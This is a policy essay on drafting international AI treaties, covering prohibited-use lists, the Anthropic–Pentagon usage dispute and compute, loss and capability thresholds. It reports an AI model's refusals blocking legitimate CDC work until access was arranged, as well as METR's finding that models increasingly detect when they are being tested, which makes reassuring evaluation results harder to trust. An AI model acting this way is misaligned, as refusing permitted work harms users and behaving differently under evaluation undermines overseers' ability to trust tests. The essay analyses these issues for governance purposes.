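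The parties' working group on strengthening the treaty dates from 2022 and needs consensus. It failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, 2025). After the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates progress because the passages on verification mostly set out what a further group should discuss. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding", and that Iran and Russia had objected to the direction of the talks in earlier sessions. Export controls also remained deeply contested (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

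The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. They warn that rules on military AI could end up like the BWC, with governments signing treaties and reporting voluntarily without any verification. CBW Events, however, gives the BWC much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared. The treaty probably did help by making these weapons disreputable, but they are also hard to control in battle, so it is difficult to say how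 much restraint was due to the law.

### A general-purpose criterion for AI models

A drafter who copied the technique for AI might write: *Each party undertakes never to develop, acquire, retain or transfer general-purpose models, except where intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.*

The condition on quantities would do almost nothing, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. A bank that runs 5,000 copies to answer customers' questions is no more suspicious than a bank that runs one, and an intruder may need only one copy to find a way into a power company's network. The closest equivalent to quantity is the computing power used to run the model, which limits how much work it can do. The amount used might reveal a huge operation, such as a government reading all its citizens' messages, but a fraud ring and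 a call centre could use similar amounts.

A model's type is better evidence of its purpose, but only if the model is specialised. A model built solely to make viruses deadlier is hard to reconcile with a permitted purpose, as sarin would be at a waterworks. A frontier model is consistent with almost any purpose its owner states.

Nobody can determine a model's purpose by examining its weights. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) face a similar problem, because a molecule of nitrogen mustard is the same in a drug and in an artillery shell. They therefore look at the factory, the munitions and the accounts. The equivalents for AI are the instructions people give a model, the tools they connect it to and the records of its use, all of which they can change or delete quickly.

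The hardest problem in applying the exception to AI is that the same copy of a model can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. A government can divide its stock of nitrogen mustard by purpose and destroy the surplus, because a dose given to a patient cannot also be loaded into a shell. But the same copy of a model can be used both to write a hospital's software and to attack a power company. If one permitted purpose is enough to qualify for the exception, every general-purpose model qualifies and the ban covers none of them, whereas if any prohibited purpose disqualifies a model, a single criminal customer makes it unlawful for millions of other people.

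A list of permitted purposes for AI would also be difficult to write. The weapons conventions can permit "other peaceful purposes" because they address one kind of wrong, the hostile use of poison or disease. AI can be used for fraud, mass surveillance and discrimination in hiring, all of which can take place in peacetime without a weapon. The criterion spared the CWC's negotiators from listing every chemical, but AI negotiators who adopted it would still have to decide which purposes to forbid.

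A drafter could instead apply the criterion to an AI system, meaning a model together with its instructions, data and tools: *No one may adapt or operate an AI system except for permitted purposes, and its training data, tools and safeguards must be consistent with those purposes.* If a company claimed to sell a chemistry tutor for schools, but had removed the safeguards against questions about nerve agents and connected the system to a laboratory that makes chemicals to order, the mismatch would be evidence against the company, just as having 800 kilograms of nitrogen mustard would be evidence against a country with few patients. This version is workable, but it regulates use and does not limit who may hold the underlying model.

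### What drafters can still borrow

The conventions' bans extend well to weapons designed with AI. Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", words that governments agreed decades before anyone could design a virus with AI. In August 2026 the working group's chair drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. A government that produced such a virus as a weapon would violate the BWC as it stands. The CWC would likewise cover the toxic molecules that MegaSyn proposed if somebody made them to poison people. The BWC's treatment of a design that exists only as a computer file is less clear, because Article I refers to agents and toxins, although a government that designs an agent for hostile use is arguably already developing it.

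An AI treaty could also put its general ban in the main text and its technical details, such as compute thresholds, in an annex that parties can change without ratification. Changing the annex would need to be faster than under the CWC. The first Novichok proposal took 13 months to adopt and another six to take effect, even after a nerve agent attack had made the gap in the CWC's lists obvious.

The duty to legislate transfers most easily to AI, and it matters more there because companies and private individuals hold so many of the models. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with no chemical weapons to destroy, has copied the CWC's definition into its own law (available on PacLII, a database of Pacific legislation). If enough countries passed matching laws on AI, there would be fewer places to build a prohibited system legally.

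## Writing a list of prohibited uses

Negotiators who want to forbid the use of AI for particular purposes usually write a list of prohibited uses. Several such lists already exist, and they differ in legal force, in whom they bind and in how much they exempt.

The best-known list of prohibited uses is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The 2024 text banned eight practices, including social scoring, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading people's emotions at work or school. Amendments in 2026 added two more. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence rules out social scoring and mass surveillance in a single sentence. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has no list, but Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy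 or the rule of law.

In October 2024 the Biden administration gave US national security agencies a list of prohibited AI uses. A year later two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Whom it binds | Main exceptions | Uses or capabilities? |
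|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (2024) | Binding, with fines | Suppliers and users of AI systems in the EU, including public bodies | Military, defence and national security; some police uses of live facial recognition | Uses |
| AI Act amendments (2026) | Binding, with fines | The same | The same security exemption; consent; suppliers with adequate safeguards | Uses, plus a capability test for suppliers |
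| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Non-binding | Nobody; it addresses member states | None stated for the two uses | Uses |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | States, which then regulate others | National defence; national security, if the state wishes | Uses, which each state chooses |
| US national security list (2024) | Binding inside the executive branch | Defence and intelligence agencies | Written into individual items | Uses |
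| Global Call (2025) | Non-binding | Nobody; it addresses governments | None | Both |

The two texts with legal force in more than one country also have the widest security exemptions. The AI Act would not cover an intelligence service that used AI to monitor a whole population, and the service's government could choose not to apply the convention to it, although human rights law would still apply. UNESCO's sentence contains no such exemption, but it is not legally binding.

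The American list applied to the agencies that the other texts leave out. It barred them from tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, and removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Some items forbade only what was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech.

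A president could issue this list without Congress, and the next president could discard it in the same way. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints", as Techdirt reports. That instruction concerned companies' restrictions on their products, not the government's own list, but it also favored fewer limits on use. It is unclear whether any agency still treats the 2024 list as binding.

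The Global Call is the only one of these texts that separates uses of AI from AI "behaviors". Its examples of forbidden uses include giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons and deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Its examples of forbidden behaviours include self-replication without human authorisation. The organisers endorse none of the examples and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

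Some items do not fit neatly under their headings. An item on mass persuasion appears under uses, but it covers only systems that are more persuasive than human experts and that somebody uses to manipulate large populations, so it also depends on a capability. An item on cyberattacks appears under behaviours, but it forbids the "uncontrolled release" of capable systems, which is a rule on transfer. To turn the Call into a treaty, a drafter would first have to sort its items by whether each one forbids developing, releasing or using a system.

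The organisers say that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six concerns: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Since the same campaign convened all the workshops, this is weak evidence of agreement among governments. The six do not include mass surveillance, although the Call says all 193 UNESCO members have adopted a ban on it. This overstates the commitment, because UNESCO's Recommendation is non-binding and does not define mass surveillance, and the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted it in 2021.

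### How the EU extended its list to general-purpose systems

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot, Grok. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* cites an estimate by the research group AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. No item in Article 5 clearly covered this. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a new ban on 7 May (Euronews, 2026), and it took effect on 2 December (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

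The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added two items. One covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

A ban limited to apps made for undressing people would have missed Grok, because xAI built it as a general-purpose chatbot. The amendment avoids this by treating suppliers and users differently. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A supplier breaks it by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the material. A supplier also breaks it by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant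 technical modification.

Euronews described the provisional agreement as a ban on systems "specifically designed" to make such content, and said that developers of large models would have to build permanent blocks into their software. The final text is broader in scope, since a system can fall under the ban whatever its maker designed it for. But it requires adequate safeguards rather than perfect ones, which is milder than the permanent blocks Euronews described. Because the text regulates AI systems, a company that publishes only a model's weights could argue that it does not supply a system.

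A month before the agreement, AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, had warned about overreach in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026). It asked lawmakers not to hold suppliers liable for misuse by others if the suppliers had taken appropriate precautions, and was particularly concerned about open-source AI. The safeguards clause meets much of this request, but leaves open whether retraining a model to remove its safeguards counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does not, the publisher of an open-weight image model might breach the ban because users can easily remove the model's safeguards.

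The new ban also has a gap because the Act's rules for users do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore does not breach Article 5, although national criminal law may apply.

For an international rule on general-purpose AI, this is a better model than the protocol on blinding lasers. It names a harm and applies to a capable system only if the supplier has done too little to prevent that harm. It works well for images partly because a regulator can test a system by requesting an image and looking at the result. It would be much harder to apply to fraud, because the prohibited output may be an ordinary business letter.

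### Drafting one item: social scoring

UNESCO's members could all accept the Recommendation's sentence against "social scoring" because it does not define the term, but a binding rule needs more detail. China was among the states that adopted the Recommendation, even though local governments there had already experimented with scoring their residents.

Suppose a city gives its residents points for volunteering, deducts points for littering and late library books, and uses the totals to decide who gets public housing. Whether a ban covers the city depends on five choices in how the ban is written.

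| Choice | Narrower version | Wider version | A case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Keeping a general score of people's behaviour over time | Any evaluation of people by their behaviour | A single check of a housing applicant's references |
| Actor | Public authorities | Anyone | A landlords' association that scores tenants |
| Intent or effect | Scoring in order to punish | Scoring that leads to worse treatment | The city, if it says it only rewards volunteers |
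| Exceptions | Any scoring that national law authorises | None | The city, if it passes a by-law |
| Penalty | Fines for companies only | Fines or court orders for public bodies too | The city, since it is not a company |

The European Commission's 2021 draft covered only public authorities and those acting for them, so the landlords could have gone on scoring tenants. The final Act covers anyone, but it limits the conduct to evaluating or classifying people "over a certain period of time". The score must also lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or is out of proportion to the behaviour.

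Losing a flat over late library books would probably meet both conditions, while losing it after wrecking the previous one would meet neither. The Act therefore doesn't need to list ordinary credit scores and references as exceptions, but someone has to judge what is "unrelated" or disproportionate. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that every item in Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

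A rule that depended on intent would be easier to evade, because the city could describe the scheme as a reward for good citizens. Under a rule based on effects, it matters that residents without points wait longer for a home. Drafters can also use both tests. The Act's ban on manipulation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

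Exceptions need the most care in an international text. An exception for "scoring authorised by law", for example, would let each government exempt itself by passing a law. An exception should depend on facts that other states or a court can examine, such as whether the scored behaviour bears directly on the decision.

Exceptions can also come from politics more than principle. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act bans practices that always put fundamental rights at risk. By that reasoning, police should never be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. But the Act allows them to use it to search for suspects in certain crimes that carry at least four years in prison (INNOQ, *Prohibited AI Practices*).

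The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act. This could deter the landlords' software supplier, but it may not affect the city, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. That is a serious weakness in a ban on a practice that people associate mainly with governments. A treaty could require each party to let residents challenge a score in court and to let judges order its deletion.

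A treaty clause might read: *No public authority or private body may use an AI system to rate people by their conduct in one part of life and treat them worse in another because of the rating.* This would cover the city and the landlords, but also American insurers that set car premiums partly by credit history, and a school that used software to reject applicants with convictions for violence. Negotiators could exclude the school by allowing ratings of conduct that is directly relevant to the decision. The insurers would say that credit history is directly relevant because it helps predict claims. Negotiators would have to decide whether to accept this argument, since no definition of social scoring can settle the question.

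### What a list can do

A list gives clearer notice than general law does. A company that wants to sell emotion-reading software to schools could study human rights law at length without learning whether the sale is legal. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans such software in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But even a short list needs explaining. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission published its long *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are non-binding, so a company that follows them has no guarantee that a court will agree.

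Some items in Article 5 ban a practice only under certain conditions, so readers need to read each item in full to know what it forbids. Consent decides whether an intimate image falls under the 2026 ban, and prior authorisation can make live facial recognition lawful. According to the guide to the Act cited above, no assessment, documentation or consent can make a listed practice lawful, which is a fair description of most items but not of these two.

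Listing a use as prohibited can also stigmatize it. In February 2026, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials evidently consider the label damaging, but they can still disagree with others about which activities deserve it.

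Governments can copy a list into national law, and companies can copy it into contracts. Both are easier if each item names an act and a person responsible for it. "No mass surveillance" suits a declaration, but a prosecutor or a contract lawyer would need to know how many people an agency has to watch to violate the ban, what information it has to gather, and whether it matters that the information was already public.

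The Council of Europe convention requires governments to assess whether to ban certain uses of AI, but does not specify which ones. This helped accommodate countries with different laws, but a government can comply by carrying out the assessment and deciding that it needs no bans. A treaty could make the duty more useful by requiring every party to assess the same set of uses and publish its conclusions with reasons.

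### What a list leaves out

A list of prohibited uses covers only what its drafters thought of. The AI Act became law in 2024 without a ban on fake intimate images, and more than 11 months passed between the Grok scandal and the day the new ban took effect, which was quick by legislative standards. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changes, but changing it takes an ordinary EU law. A treaty amendment that dozens of parliaments had to ratify would take longer. Governments may also be less willing to let officials add a banned use to an annex than to let them add a chemical.

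Lists of prohibited uses do not address malfunction, and they are also weak against harm that results from combining permitted steps. Suppose a police force wants a file on everyone who attends protests. It buys phone location data from a broker, collects public social media posts, and uses a general-purpose model to match the two and summarise the findings about each person. Each step may be lawful, and a rule against "AI surveillance cameras" would cover none of them. Before AI, the work of reading all this material limited how many people the police could watch, so lawmakers had little reason to set a legal limit.

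Drafters can reduce this problem by prohibiting a result rather than the steps that lead to it, for example by forbidding authorities to compile profiles of people they do not suspect of any offence. This works for a police force, which has one goal and keeps files. It works less well for an intruder who splits a cyberattack into small programming requests and sends them to several companies' models, because no single company sees all the requests and their purpose becomes clear only when the attack happens.

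### Evidence that lists change behaviour

There is little public evidence that Article 5 has itself led to fines or made companies withdraw products. This does not show that it has failed, because authorities could not impose fines under it until August 2025, and several member states were late in appointing those authorities. Companies may also have dropped plans without announcing it. The ban on fake intimate images is too recent to have a record.

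The cases against Clearview AI show what enforcing Article 5 is likely to involve. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. Before Article 5 applied, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and rejected the Dutch authority's jurisdiction. Article 5 now explicitly forbids the practice and allows larger fines, but they are still as hard to collect from a company without European assets.

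Companies have sometimes withdrawn features before a ban existed. Microsoft announced in 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, that it would stop offering software that inferred people's emotions from their faces. In mid-January 2026, the social network X said that its chatbot, Grok, would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Critics and regulators in several countries had attacked the feature for two weeks, and some regulators were relying on laws about online content. Public pressure was the faster remedy in that case, but it depended on victims and journalists being able to see the images. They would not be able to see a hidden use, such as compiling a secret police file.

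### A company's list against a government

AI companies have their own lists of prohibited uses, usually called usage policies, which customers accept by contract. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons tested whether such a list can restrain a state.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. One of the two disputed limits, on mass surveillance, protected only Americans, so it was much narrower than UNESCO's sentence.

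When the Pentagon asked it in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or treat it as indispensable by using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide its models without restrictions.

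Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then made the designation under two separate laws.

Both sides had a serious argument. In Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*|

The America First Policy Institute defended the Pentagon in a statement, arguing that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product they depend on. Anthropic argued that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If the Pentagon was right that mass surveillance is already illegal, its formula of "all lawful uses" already excluded it.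 The real disagreement was about surveillance that the law does not clearly forbid, and about who decides which uses are allowed.

Anthropic had almost no means of enforcing its list. The district court found that the limits were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's requests to the model, and it could not change the model or shut it down once it was on military systems. The military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody had told it.

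The Pentagon still saw the list as a claim to a veto. One official said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The episode shows drafters why it is safer to write exceptions down in advance than to make them depend on one party's consent in the middle of an operation.

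A company can also train its model to refuse requests for uses on the list. This is harder for a customer to ignore, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's requests until the company arranged suitable access.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon's decision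 reasonable and cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. That danger comes mainly from limits inside a model, but the dispute was about limits in a contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

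A final victory for Anthropic would not make its list binding on the Pentagon. Even Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier, as it had largely done by September. The list let Anthropic withhold its own product, with serious consequences for the company, but it could not prevent the prohibited uses. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to keep the same two limits, according to the Global Call. If every leading developer kept them, a government would have fewer alternatives, although it could still turn to open-weight models or build its own.

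A treaty could support such refusals with a clause like this: *No party may penalise a supplier for refusing to provide an AI system for a use that this agreement prohibits.* This clause would have helped Anthropic only if the United States had already agreed to prohibit the two uses in dispute and the treaty's security exemption had not covered them.

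## Setting a limit on capability or development

Anthropic's contract could not stop the Pentagon from finding another model with the same abilities. A limit on capability or development would apply to every developer, but it needs a trigger that determines which models it covers. Drafters can base the trigger on the amount of computing used to train the model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, or a written description of the system they want to forbid.

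Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computing it will take, so compute is the natural trigger for a limit on development. Test results are better evidence of danger, but developers cannot test a model before it exists. A limit can also describe the feared system directly, though someone still has to decide which real systems fit the description.

### How to count training compute

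The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two while the model makes its prediction and four while the algorithm works out how to correct the model.

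A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP. That is just under the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should then include only those. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model with 21 billion active parameters, on 8.1 trillion tokens took 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 236 billion of the model's parameters would give more than 10^25, so a treaty should refer to the operations a developer performs and treat the formula as a way of estimating them.

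The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes successful behavior more likely. The AI Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If the developer in the example spent another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold. If later training didn't count, developers could stay under the threshold by shifting work to that stage.

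### What follows above the EU's line

Below 10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example would still have to meet the duties for general-purpose models, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Above that threshold, it would also have to meet the systemic-risk duties, which include evaluating the model through adversarial testing, or trying to make it misbehave. Smith and colleagues note that open-source developers are exempt from some of the ordinary duties but none of the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

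The Act requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but names no tests and leaves much of the detail to codes of practice. These duties have applied to providers since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement history is too short to show whether the threshold changes what developers do.

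### Why a compute threshold ages

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

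Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and training data from different years to test what caused the gains in efficiency. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. Together, these gains nearly doubled efficiency each year on average. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, so the rate may differ for frontier models.

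The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^21 |

At the middle rate, developers in four years would need little more than 10^23 FLOP to match a model that just triggers the systemic-risk duties today. The Commission begins to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could keep lowering the systemic-risk threshold, but each reduction would cover more developers and more harmless models.

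Distillation makes the problem worse, because a count of the small model's own compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Adding the compute used to generate the larger model's answers helps only a little, and a developer that collects those answers from a rival's hosted model may not know how much compute they required.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length each time they answer, and no training threshold counts the computing this takes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pre-training was about equally good, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, though, which a threshold can count. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four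 capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

### Could a limit use pretraining loss instead?

A drafter could also measure what training achieved instead of how much computing it took. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity converts that loss into the number of equally likely options the model is, in effect, choosing between.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

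The evaluation organisation METR analysed OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and a withheld sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If negotiators had set a limit 0.156 below the level of early 2026, they would have expected OpenAI to reach it in about seven years on the old trend, but it would take about one year on the new trend.

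The analysis does not imply that models are becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since noted that two broader capability measures show no such break. METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

It is also unclear from the curve what caused the acceleration or how long it will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that the delayed research and spare computing power then took effect together. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts a suggestion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits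 the sample is small.

A limit on loss alone would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz observes that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training and reasoning made the models much better. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that limiting pre-training would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

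Governments would have trouble comparing results, because companies divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI's test sample is private code. Chinese inspectors could not reproduce the measurement without the code, and any developer that obtained the code could train on it. A treaty would need a body that both sides trusted to hold a secret sample and run the test.

### What capability tests can prove

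A treaty could require precautions for any model with a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent. The developer would hope for a low score on a test of that capability. A high score proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, although it may do less well outside them. For example, METR's *Notes* describe a check of AI-written software changes that had passed a standard coding test. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of those changes.

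A low score is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the testers did not get the model to do the task. The model's safeguards may have made it refuse, or it may have needed better tools or more time. Someone may also improve the model later. In an experiment described in the same notes, a small amount of fine-tuning raised four models' ability to control their written reasoning from 2.9 to 8.8 per cent, on tasks unlike those in the fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a little extra training can change a score, although it did not test a dangerous capability.

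A model might also detect that it is being tested. METR found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from tests of capability. The models often detect that a setting looks fake or that a task is a trap. This makes a reassuring result harder to trust, although it does not show that the models hide dangerous abilities.

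A treaty therefore has to specify how hard testers must try. A clause might read: *This article applies to a model that completes a listed task in at least one of ten attempts, with its safeguards disabled and after its testers have made reasonable efforts to improve its performance.* An annex could set the tools, budget and fine-tuning that "reasonable efforts" require. The rule should also require developers to repeat the test after major changes to a model, since a result applies only to the version tested.

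No international body has the authority to set these tests. Each country's AI safety institute could test its own developers under a common protocol, so that no company had to give its weights to a foreign government. But governments would have to trust each other's test results, even though each may want to protect its own companies. The parties could allow foreign experts to observe the tests, or appoint a joint technical body to write the tasks. That body would have to keep some biological and chemical tasks secret, because publishing them might help someone plan an attack and could let developers train their models to pass them.

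### How far the United States and China agree

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are converging on testing for four extreme risks. These are cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It also argues that there is rough agreement on applying special scrutiny to models trained with about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, if they are also far more capable than earlier models.

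The evidence that China and the United States have similar concerns is stronger than the evidence that they agree on rules. For China, the article cites a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and its partner Concordia that requires tests before release, and documents from TC260, a standards committee. For the United States, it cites a June 2026 executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. Neither country has accepted the other's tests or a duty to withhold a model that performs badly on tests.

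President Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, after a summit with Xi Jinping had appeared to make progress (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, October 2026). The two governments have continued to discuss AI since. At home, Trump preferred a voluntary accord with six American companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A shared list of risks would still save negotiators some time, because they could start with one or two tests that both governments already want.

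### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter agreement. They want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that it could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

Their agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These bands look very different from the EU's.

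| Training run | Compute | Under the draft agreement | Under the AI Act, for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | No approval needed | Below the general-purpose mark |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Below the general-purpose mark |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Ban on any new run this large | General-purpose duties |
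| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Ban | General-purpose duties |
| 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Ban | Systemic-risk duties as well |

Developers could keep running models they had already trained. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the parties could change the numbers later.

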